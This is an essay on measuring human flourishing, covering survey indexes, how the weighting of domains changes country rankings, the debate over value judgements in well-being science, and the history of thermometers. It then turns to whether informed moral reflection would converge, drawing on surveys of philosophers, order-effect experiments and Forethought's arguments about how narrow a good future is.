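The psychologist Carol Ryff uses six scales: autonomy, personal growth, purpose in life, positive relations with others, self-acceptance and environmental mastery (the ability to make good use of one's surroundings). Martin Seligman, also a psychologist, lists five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) tests an index with five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. A longer version adds financial and material stability.

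Ryff, Seligman and VanderWeele give overlapping lists of what makes up flourishing, but only Ryff's includes autonomy and only VanderWeele's includes health. Seligman includes an element only if it contributes to well-being, many people pursue it for its own sake, and researchers can measure it separately from the others. Researchers could use surveys to check the last two conditions, but applying the first requires a view about what well-being is.

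The scoring also depends on such views. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* describes autonomy on Ryff's scales as judging oneself by one's own standards. A woman who judges herself by whether her family approves of her will therefore score lower. How she judges herself is a descriptive fact, but the claim that her life goes less well because of it is evaluative. Similarly, a man who has been contented and unchanged for thirty years will score low on personal growth.

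Some questions require people to make the value judgement themselves. In VanderWeele's index, respondents rate the statement "I always act to promote good in all circumstances" from 0 to 10 for how true it is of them. Their answers are descriptive facts about what they think of themselves. But a fanatic might sincerely answer 10, while a conscientious nurse who remembers her lapses answers 6. If researchers treat these answers as measures of character, they will rank the fanatic above the nurse. To correct this, the researchers would have to decide for themselves what promoting good involves.

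The other question about character is whether people can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. This ability is often useful, but a person with a year to live may have little reason to exercise it.

### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest study to use these questions began publishing results in 2025. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories across all six populated continents. The samples are nationally representative and range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years.

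Some researchers define flourishing as the degree to which a person attains a state in which all aspects of her life are good, including her community and surroundings. This definition contains the word "good", so it isn't descriptive. They accept that people in different cultures understand "good" differently, but argue that there is enough common ground to start measuring.

The index averages twelve answers, two for each of the six domains. The financial questions ask how often people worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing, and people who never worry score 10. National averages range from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. Some of this gap may come from how people use the scale, since people can answer modestly out of politeness.

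Across all the countries, average flourishing is about 7.0 among people under 50 and 7.36 among those aged 80 or over. Employees average 7.20, and unemployed people looking for work average 6.51. Married people average 7.34, and divorced people 6.85. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67, and those who never attend average 6.86. Adults who remember abuse in childhood score about a third of a point lower than others, after adjusting for other childhood circumstances. These figures don't establish causes. Flourishing people may be more likely to marry, for example, and unhappy adults may remember their childhoods differently.

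Some patterns vary by country. In India and Tanzania, married people report less flourishing than single people, and in Poland and Tanzania flourishing mostly falls with age. Other patterns depend on the choice of domains. Ratings of physical health fall with age while the overall index rises, so an index that gave enough weight to physical health would show older people flourishing less.

### How weights reverse the order of two countries

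VanderWeele and colleagues do not decide whether financial security is part of flourishing or only a cause of it, so they publish rankings with and without it. Indonesia ranks first in both, and the United Kingdom, Turkey and Japan rank lowest. But including the financial questions moves India from 12th to 19th and Sweden from 18th to 13th.

Brazil and Sweden change places. Without the financial questions, Brazil averages 7.63 and Sweden 7.04. With them, Brazil averages 7.02 and Sweden 7.10. Since the financial questions are two of the twelve, we can work out that the average financial score must be about 4.0 in Brazil and 7.4 in Sweden. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to finance, the scores are:

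Brazil = 7.63(1 − w) + 3.97w = 7.63 − 3.66w

Sweden = 7.04(1 − w) + 7.40w = 7.04 + 0.36w

These are equal when w = 0.59/4.02, or about 15%.

| Weight on finance | Brazil | Sweden | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 7.04 | Brazil |
| 10% | 7.26 | 7.08 | Brazil |
| One sixth (equal weights for all domains) | 7.02 | 7.10 | Sweden |
| One third | 6.41 | 7.16 | Sweden |

Which country flourishes more depends on how much financial worry matters compared with everything else. A larger sample would not settle the order, because the published margins of error are already only a few hundredths of a point. Equal weights are not neutral either, because splitting health into two domains would lower the weight on finance.

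If one country scored higher than another in every domain, it would rank higher under any set of positive weights. In other cases, researchers need a way to choose the weights. They could give the most weight to the answers that best predict the others, but an answer can predict the others well without mattering most. Or they could ask people how much of one domain they would give up for more of another. The weights would then be descriptive facts about preferences, and the measure would need the same defence as Railton's account of a person's good.

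### Whether pleasure and flourishing scales measure different things

The choice of domains would matter less if all the scales measured the same thing. Psychologists call questions about pleasant feelings and satisfaction hedonic, and questions about things like purpose and growth eudaimonic. They disagree about whether hedonic and eudaimonic scales measure different things.

In *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, Baselmans and Bartels (2018) used data on about 108,000 people for eudaimonic well-being and 222,000 for hedonic well-being. The two kinds of well-being had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic differences influence both, was 0.78.

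Other studies support both sides. In data from more than 21,500 people, *The structure of well-being* finds six factors and an underlying general factor that covers both hedonic and eudaimonic questions. But in *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being*, Ryff's scales mostly group together, separately from questions about feelings and satisfaction. *The Associations Between Happiness Motives and Well-Being in China* finds no significant relationship between people's hedonic and eudaimonic motives, though people may not attain the kind of well-being they seek.

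Evidence that doesn't come from questionnaires could help. According to *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, people with higher eudaimonic scores show less of the gene activity pattern linked to adversity, while hedonic scores have no independent connection with it. *More Questions than Answers* replies that the main questionnaire behind this research doesn't separate the two kinds of well-being. The two scores correlate very highly, and a reanalysis of 122 people's answers gave little support for treating them as two factors. Supporters of the gene findings say that the high correlation didn't distort their results and that Ryff's scales gave similar results.

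If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.53 means that about a third of people will score above average on one scale and below average on the other. Some of these mismatches will come from careless or inconsistent answers. If 80% of the variation in each score is real and the rest is random error, the correlation between the underlying qualities would be 0.53/0.8, or about 0.66. Other errors raise the measured correlation, since a person in a good mood may give high answers to everything.

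Even a very high correlation would not show that pleasure and flourishing are the same thing. Height and weight are correlated, but they are different quantities. Pleasure and a sense of purpose, for example, may be correlated because friends can provide both. Boyd's theory predicts such correlations because he thinks human goods help to sustain one another, and a hedonist can explain them by saying that the other goods cause pleasure. The two views disagree about cases where a person has pleasure without the other goods, such as Nozick's experience machine, and a correlation among people in ordinary circumstances is little evidence about those cases.

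### Claims that mix fact and value

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks researchers should openly accept value judgements in this science. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a claim "mixed" if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relationship.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement.

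Researchers can test whether long commutes go with lower well-being, but first they have to decide what well-being is, and that decision limits what they can find. They can't use a life-satisfaction survey to identify a person who is doing well but always complains, or a measure of pleasant feelings to identify a tortured artist whose life is going well.

Ernest Nagel, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, wanted to keep value judgements separate from testing. He distinguished appraising, which endorses an ideal, from estimating, which only determines how far something fits it. Scientists would then make only conditional claims, such as "If well-being is satisfaction with life, people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being". People who define well-being differently can still accept this claim.

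Alexandrova objects that scientists still have to choose which definitions to put after the "if". They can't adopt their community's definition, because its members disagree, and they can't test every proposed definition. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but further choices come up throughout the research. For example, a researcher who studies divorce has to decide whether to look only for loss or also for personal growth. Alexandrova thinks that scientists often make such choices well because of what they have learned from the facts, and that a strict division of labour would waste this knowledge.

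She worries more that researchers will impose a definition which the people they study have good reason to reject, or that they won't notice they are making a value judgement at all. Other fields can inherit the second problem when they borrow these measures. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, cite VanderWeele's domains in a proposal for AI systems that support flourishing, and warn that hidden normative beliefs could make such systems paternalistic.

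Alexandrova proposes three rules. Researchers should state the value judgements behind their measures. They should then check whether a finding holds on all the main views of well-being. If it doesn't, they should put the choice of measure to a discussion that includes experts, policymakers and a representative sample of the people it will affect.

The second rule sorts the results on flourishing quite well. The finding about unemployment would probably hold on most views of well-being, but the finding about age would not for someone who cares mainly about physical health. The effect of income also seemed to depend on the measure. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Kahneman and others later concluded that emotional well-being keeps rising with income for most people, so further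 research can sometimes remove an apparent conflict between measures.

As an example of the third rule, Alexandrova describes how the United Kingdom's statistics office asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what it should measure. The result was a long list that includes happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't provide a ranking until someone decides how much weight each item gets.

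Peters (2020) defends Nagel in *Values in science*. He argues that we could treat choosing a definition as a step before the science starts, so the science itself might be free of values. Scientists could use a majority's definition, report how many people accept each one, or choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet. A division of labour need not waste what scientists have learned, since philosophers and voters who did their job properly would listen to them. Peters also thinks that conditional claims already protect against both of Alexandrova's dangers, because they state the definition without recommending it.

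Peters seems right that conditional claims can be purely descriptive. "If flourishing is the average of these twelve answers, Sweden flourishes more than Brazil" is true whatever anyone values. But it is also true that Brazil flourishes more if we leave out the two financial questions. To know which country is closer to a good future, we have to choose between the two definitions, and Peters doesn't offer a way to choose without a value judgement.

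This doesn't show that value is irreducible. Alexandrova deliberately leaves open whether value judgements state facts. If Railton is right, for example, the judgement that financial security is good for a person is a claim about what her informed self would want. Public discussion can make a measure legitimate, but it can't guarantee that it is correct, since everyone in the discussion could make the same mistake.

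### How people came to trust thermometers

The people who made the first thermometers faced a similar problem. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains how they dealt with it before the modern theory of heat existed.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early choices included snow, a candle flame and the most severe winter cold. Freezing and boiling water worked much better, but they didn't settle how to measure the temperatures in between. A mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer could all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26.

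Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a temperature, X, but can only see the height of a liquid, Y. To infer X from Y we need a law, X = f(Y), and we can't test the law without already knowing X.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve the problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so he expected the mixture to be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm it by each degree. John Dalton denied this, and nobody could check the assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

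In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed far fewer assumptions. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees, even above 300°C.

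Scientists therefore relied on agreement between instruments, because a theory of heat could not yet tell them which thermometers were right. This assumed that a real property has at most one value in a given situation, so if two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct. Two types of thermometer could each have passed his test and still disagreed with each other.

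Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated furnace temperatures from how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, and NYU quotes Chang's judgement that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The main strength of the critics' methods was that they agreed with one another. Thermodynamics later explained why good thermometers agree.

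### Whether flourishing research has anything similar

Flourishing researchers do check for agreement, commonly with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, up to a maximum of 1. For the twelve questions in the Global Flourishing Study, it ranges from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong. These values are respectable, but each person answers all the questions on the same occasion, so her mood or her way of using the scale can affect every answer. A high alpha also doesn't justify the weights, as Brazil and Sweden show.

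A better equivalent of Regnault's test would compare separate indexes of flourishing. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* ranks 162 countries using surveys from 2009 to 2019, and its top three are New Zealand, Ireland and Australia. In the Global Flourishing Study, which doesn't cover New Zealand or Ireland, Australia comes 16th out of 22 countries. This is a large difference for two indexes of the same thing, even though countries can change in a few years.

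In the study of 162 countries, national scores on the flourishing index have a correlation of 0.75 with those on Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible. Denmark ranks in the top three on the ladder but 13th for flourishing, partly because it scores lower than New Zealand on purpose and character.

If the two flourishing indexes disagree, we can't infer that at least one is wrong, as we could with two thermometers, because each index may correctly give the average of its own questions. The principle of single value applies only if flourishing is one quantity, and VanderWeele and colleagues describe it as having many dimensions, with no uniquely correct way to divide them. Luchetti, in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, warns that circular reasoning threatens psychological measurement when there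 is no independent way to check what a procedure measures.

Averaging ratings, like Kahneman's summing of pleasure, also requires the distances between ratings to be meaningful. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi examines whether attributes such as happiness have such distances or only an order. Optimists about measuring these attributes point out that temperature also began as a ranking. The psychologist Joel Michell replies that what happened with temperature need not happen with everything that comes in degrees. Larroulet Philippi finds no argument that should make the optimists give up, but thinks they still have a lot to prove.

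The history of thermometers gives the optimists another reason for hope. People first recognised hot and cold by touch, then used those sensations to develop instruments that later corrected them. Researchers studying flourishing could similarly start from clear cases, such as the judgement that a life of hunger and loneliness goes badly, and later revise some judgements based on what they find. But unlike sensations of warmth, these starting judgements are already evaluations.

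The best support for a descriptive measure would be agreement between indexes that teams with different values had built separately, using self-reports, friends' reports, behaviour and health records. The indexes would have to rank people in the same order without anyone adjusting the weights to make them agree. Ranking people who have every good above people who have none would prove little, since almost any weights give that result. Much stronger evidence would come from agreement about people with good health but few friends, or with a strong sense of purpose but little pleasure. That would suggest that the methods were detecting a single condition, perhaps one maintained by the mechanisms that Boyd thinks hold human goods together.

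The case for a descriptive measure would be weaker if each index gave consistent results when repeated, but the indexes still disagreed about these mixed cases in line with their designers' values. Better instruments would then make the disagreement more precise without resolving it. The present evidence looks more like this pattern, although nobody seems to have run the full test.

Even if all the indexes agreed, they might be measuring something other than flourishing, such as cheerfulness or energy. People could let thermometers correct their sense of warmth because they only wanted to know how hot things were. If an index ranked a cheerful life without friends above a sadder life with them, many people would think it measured the wrong thing, and its designers would have to give them a reason to trust it over their own judgement.

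## Whether informed reflection would converge on one ideal

Two researchers who disagree about which lives flourish might come to agree if they learned more and thought longer. Philosophers call it convergence when informed reflection leads people with different ideals to the same one.

Convergence matters most to people who define a good future by idealised preferences. Railton can accept that different drinks are good for different travellers, but everyone has to share one future. If fully informed people would want incompatible futures, "what informed people would want" doesn't pick out a single ideal, and Yudkowsky's machine might find too little agreement to act on. Jackson's method of defining moral words also depends on convergence.

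Other naturalists, and non-naturalists, think an ideal can be correct even if people never agree on it. They can treat convergence as evidence, as Regnault treated agreement between air thermometers. The more people's values differed to begin with, the stronger that evidence would be. If evolution distorted everyone's values in the same direction, as Street's argument suggests it may have, everyone could converge on the same mistake. Agreement with aliens who had evolved separately would be much better evidence. Lasting disagreement wouldn't refute these views, but it would make it harder to believe that anyone has a reliable way to find out what is good.

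Constructivists such as Street do not need people to converge on one ideal. If Maria's and Ben's values support different futures even after reflection, a constructivist can say that each has reason to pursue their own. The drawback is that there may then be many ideals and no fact about which is best.

### Disagreements that more facts would settle

Some moral disagreements arise from disagreements about facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how to improve the long-run future, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

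Suppose Ann and Ben both judge an assisted dying law by the number of people it relieves of suffering, minus a penalty for each person whom relatives pressure into dying. Both set the penalty at 10. Out of every 100 people who would use the law, Ann expects 2 to be under pressure and Ben expects 20. Ann's score is 98 − (10 × 2) = 78, so she supports the law. Ben's is 80 − (10 × 20) = −120, so he opposes it. If a good study then finds that the true number is 5, both will get 95 − (10 × 5) = 45 and the disagreement will end. But if Ben's penalty is 30, his score after the study is 95 − (30 × 5) = −55. He still opposes the law, although he and Ann now accept the same facts.

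We could find out which kind of disagreement this is by asking both, before the study, how they would judge the law if the number were 5. If their answers match, the dispute is about facts, and if they differ, we can ask why Ben's penalty is higher. He may think the law would frighten many old people who never use it, which is another factual claim we can check. We can repeat this until one of them has no further facts to cite.

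The method can't rule out a fact that nobody has thought of, and it can also be hard to get people to take a fact in. Some freed Roman slaves went on to own slaves themselves, so ignorance of what it was like to be a slave can't fully explain why Romans accepted slavery. They may still have lacked other knowledge that would have changed their minds.

### What surveys of philosophers and cultures show

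Philosophers have spent more time than most people on arguments about value, so we might expect some convergence among them. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Among those who answered the question on moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. About a thousand people answered each of two more detailed questions, where they could choose more than one view.

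| Question | View | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| What is morality? | Naturalist realism | 32% |
| | Non-naturalism | 27% |
| | Constructivism | 21% |
| | Expressivism | 11% |
| | Error theory | 5% |
| What is well-being? | An objective list of goods | 53% |
| | Satisfaction of desires | 19% |
| | Pleasure or other experience | 13% |

No view of morality has the support of even a third of these philosophers. A small majority accept that there is an objective list of goods, but they can still disagree about what is on it. Philosophers also don't seem to be moving quickly towards agreement. Among people who answered both this survey and one in 2009, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points, although some individual changes may have cancelled each other out.

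These results show that long study of the arguments doesn't reliably produce agreement. They are weaker evidence about ideal reflection, because no philosopher is fully informed and a career is short. Shared training may also explain any agreement, since more than half of the respondents worked in the United States and the questions came mainly from English-language philosophy. Of those who answered another question, 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, full information and good reasoning might not be enough for convergence.

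Surveys of the general public cover a much wider range of cultures. The World Values Survey compares values across countries and over time. Forethought reports that in this survey, as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy, people tend to shift from traditional to secular values, and from a concern with survival to self-expression. Whether this makes countries more alike is disputed. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published a study in *Nature Communications* titled "Worldwide divergence of values".

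Even a clear trend towards agreement would not show that reflection caused it. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, because trade rewards conformity, or because particular countries won particular wars. Forethought's clearest example of conformity is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Surveys after 1890 would have recorded growing agreement with other Americans, but we couldn't have used them to determine whether Mormons had learned something about marriage or adapted to the law.

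### Whether the order of cases sways philosophers

Experiments, unlike surveys, can test whether an irrelevant change in how a question is presented alters people's answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They then tried to eliminate the effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman report this second study in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. In it, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects judged pairs of cases about a runaway boxcar. In one case, somebody saves five people by turning the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody saves five by pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Participants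 rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

They gave turning the boxcar an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of the scale, when they saw that case first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when they saw it second. Of those who saw turning first, 24% rated turning and pushing as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw pushing first.

The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had stable opinions about them. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the turning case came first and 56% when it came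 second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says later research has confirmed the order effects.

The study also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 32% of philosophers took the gamble, but 79% took it when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths. So some disagreements may come from mistakes in reasoning rather than missing facts or different values.

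General principles may be more stable than judgements about cases. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order accepted the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not reappear.

An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show where a thousand years of reflection would lead. Someone with that much time could consider the cases in both orders and correct for the difference. But many of these philosophers had known the cases for years, and the order still affected their judgments. The results are good evidence that ordinary expertise doesn't remove order effects, which is a reason to doubt that more expertise of the same kind would.

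### How the order of arguments can fix the result

The order in which people meet arguments and facts might also matter in the long run. Reflection is path-dependent if two people who meet the same arguments and facts in different orders end up with different ideals, and neither has a reason to change. This can happen because people judge each new idea partly by the ideas they already accept.

A simple model shows how. Maria meets three claims, and each has some initial strength for her:

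- Pleasure: only how a life feels matters (strength 6).
- Friendship: a real friendship is better than a perfect illusion of one (strength 5).
- Truth: it is good in itself to know the truth (strength 4).

Pleasure conflicts with the other two claims, Friendship and Truth. Those two support each other, so each gains 2 points when Maria accepts both. She accepts a new claim only if it is stronger than every accepted claim it conflicts with, and she then drops those claims.

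| Step | If she meets Pleasure first | If she meets Pleasure last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts Pleasure (6) | Accepts Friendship (5) |
| 2 | Rejects Friendship (5 is less than 6) | Accepts Truth, so Friendship rises to 7 and Truth to 6 |
| 3 | Rejects Truth (4 is less than 6) | Rejects Pleasure (6 is less than 7) |
| Result | A hedonist | Believes in friendship and truth |

Neither result will change if Maria goes over the three claims again, however many times she does so. She ends up a hedonist in four of the six possible orders, and believes in friendship and truth only if Pleasure comes last. The claims, their initial strengths and the rule she follows are the same in every order.

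She could avoid this by comparing whole sets of beliefs at once. Friendship and Truth together have a strength of 7 + 6 = 13, against 6 for Pleasure, so they would win in any order. If she instead preferred the simplest set that gives a definite answer, Pleasure would win in any order. Either rule removes the path dependence, but she has to choose between them, and someone who chose differently would reach a different ideal.

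Experiences can have the same effect and are harder to undo. A woman who raises children before she studies philosophy may find arguments for impartiality less convincing than if she had first read them at twenty, and she can no longer consider them without that experience. This adds to the doubts about whether one adviser could know what every life is like.

Forethought compares reflection to a walk in which each step is partly random. Two people who start together are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. In the simplest version, two people take independent random steps of one metre, forwards or backwards along a line. After n steps each, they are typically √(2n) metres apart, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and about 1,400 metres after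 a million.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If each walker goes a tenth of the way back to a common point before every random step, the typical distance between them levels off at about 3 metres. Good arguments might pull people's ideals together in the same way. Whether reflection converges depends on how strong that pull is relative to the chance influences on each person's thinking, and nobody has measured either.

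### How narrow the target is

How closely people need to agree depends on how precise an ideal has to be. If many different futures are almost as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) argues that rough agreement is not enough.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Human extinction without a worthwhile successor scores 0, and the best feasible future, the one we would get if things went exceptionally well, scores 1. A "near-best" future scores at least 0.9 and a "mostly-great" one at least 0.5. So a future falls short of mostly-great if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and such extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

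Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives, with no war and little suffering. It could still contain a serious moral mistake that its inhabitants don't notice. It might be far too small, if more happy lives make a future better. It might mistreat digital minds, or provide pleasure when what matters is achievement, or the reverse.

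Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger by treating a future's value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of others scores about 0.48. If we count that as the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good.

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile also relies on multiplication, and the same doubts apply to it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the model a major mistake because its factors can't fall below zero, although we could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. The model also assumes that the factors are independent. If human goods support one another, as Boyd thinks, the factors will tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case where all five are always equal,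 about 13% of futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one, which is still a minority but a much larger share than if the factors were independent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on this model. On some moral views, twice the resources can produce twice the value. A future confined to our galaxy would then achieve at most about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even a civilisation that used them all would lose most of that value unless it used them in almost exactly the best way.

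Views that set an upper limit on value can also be demanding, because many of them add up good and bad things separately, with a limit for each. If one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, one star system of misery may be enough to get halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled billions of galaxies with happy people would then fail to be mostly-great if it contained that much misery anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a few views that avoid both problems, and consider those implausible.

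It follows that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction could be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this is hard to believe, and some people will take it as a reason to reject the moral views that imply it. According to a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be wonderful by our standards.

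### Whether people would reach the target by reflection

If the target is this narrow, people will probably miss it unless they aim at it. Forethought concludes that it is unlikely that most people with power would both converge on the correct ideal and want to act on it, whether or not there are independent facts about value.

If there are such facts, the correct ideal may seem alien to us, as maximizing helium does in Carlsmith's example. People might discover it and not care, or avoid learning about it because they suspect it is demanding. Very capable AI advisers could help people find mistakes in their reasoning, but someone who asks how to get what he already wants won't learn that he should want something else. Greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what they could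 give without their wealth shrinking.

If there are no such facts, there may be nothing to make people's views converge. Even two people who both accept hedonism would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds no one has had yet, and on which physical systems produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity. Forethought argues that shared human nature isn't specific enough to settle all these questions.

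This argument is convincing if small differences between ideals matter enormously, but much weaker otherwise. Two hedonists who disagree slightly about the best kind of bliss might each think the other's future would be nearly as good as their own. So the pessimism about convergence depends heavily on the earlier claim that the target is narrow.

Forethought also thinks it more likely that humans, aliens and AI systems would all tend to converge, or that almost nobody would, than that humans would converge only with one another. Either something in the world, such as a felt goodness in pleasure, draws very different minds to the same ideal, or even humans have too little in common to agree exactly. Many people hope instead that human nature is enough to make humans converge, even if other minds would not.

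### Whether trade could replace agreement

People with different ideals might not need to agree if each group could get most of what it wanted. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and doesn't care what happens elsewhere, while another wants as much happiness as possible in the whole universe. If the first group gets our galaxy and the second gets the other 20 billion, both get almost everything they want. Forethought considers this kind of bargain the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

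Trade works less well when both groups want as much as possible of everything. If one wants bliss, the other wants wisdom, and they divide the universe equally, each gets half of what it could have had. They could do better by creating beings that are both blissful and wise. If such beings had 80% as much bliss as the first group could produce and 80% as much wisdom as the second could, each group would get 80% of what it could have had. But some ideals can't be combined. Two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

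Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their resources. On views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Forethought says it has not studied this problem in depth and is not sure a legal system could reliably prevent threats.

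William MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise this estimate, which is a personal judgement, to nearly 10%. After closer study he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

A bargain also depends on what each group owns at the start. If a few people hold all the power, the best ideal may have nobody to bargain for it, and animals and future people can't bargain for themselves. The starting shares affect the outcome much as the weights do in Harsanyi's sum, and people with different ideals will disagree about what those shares should be.
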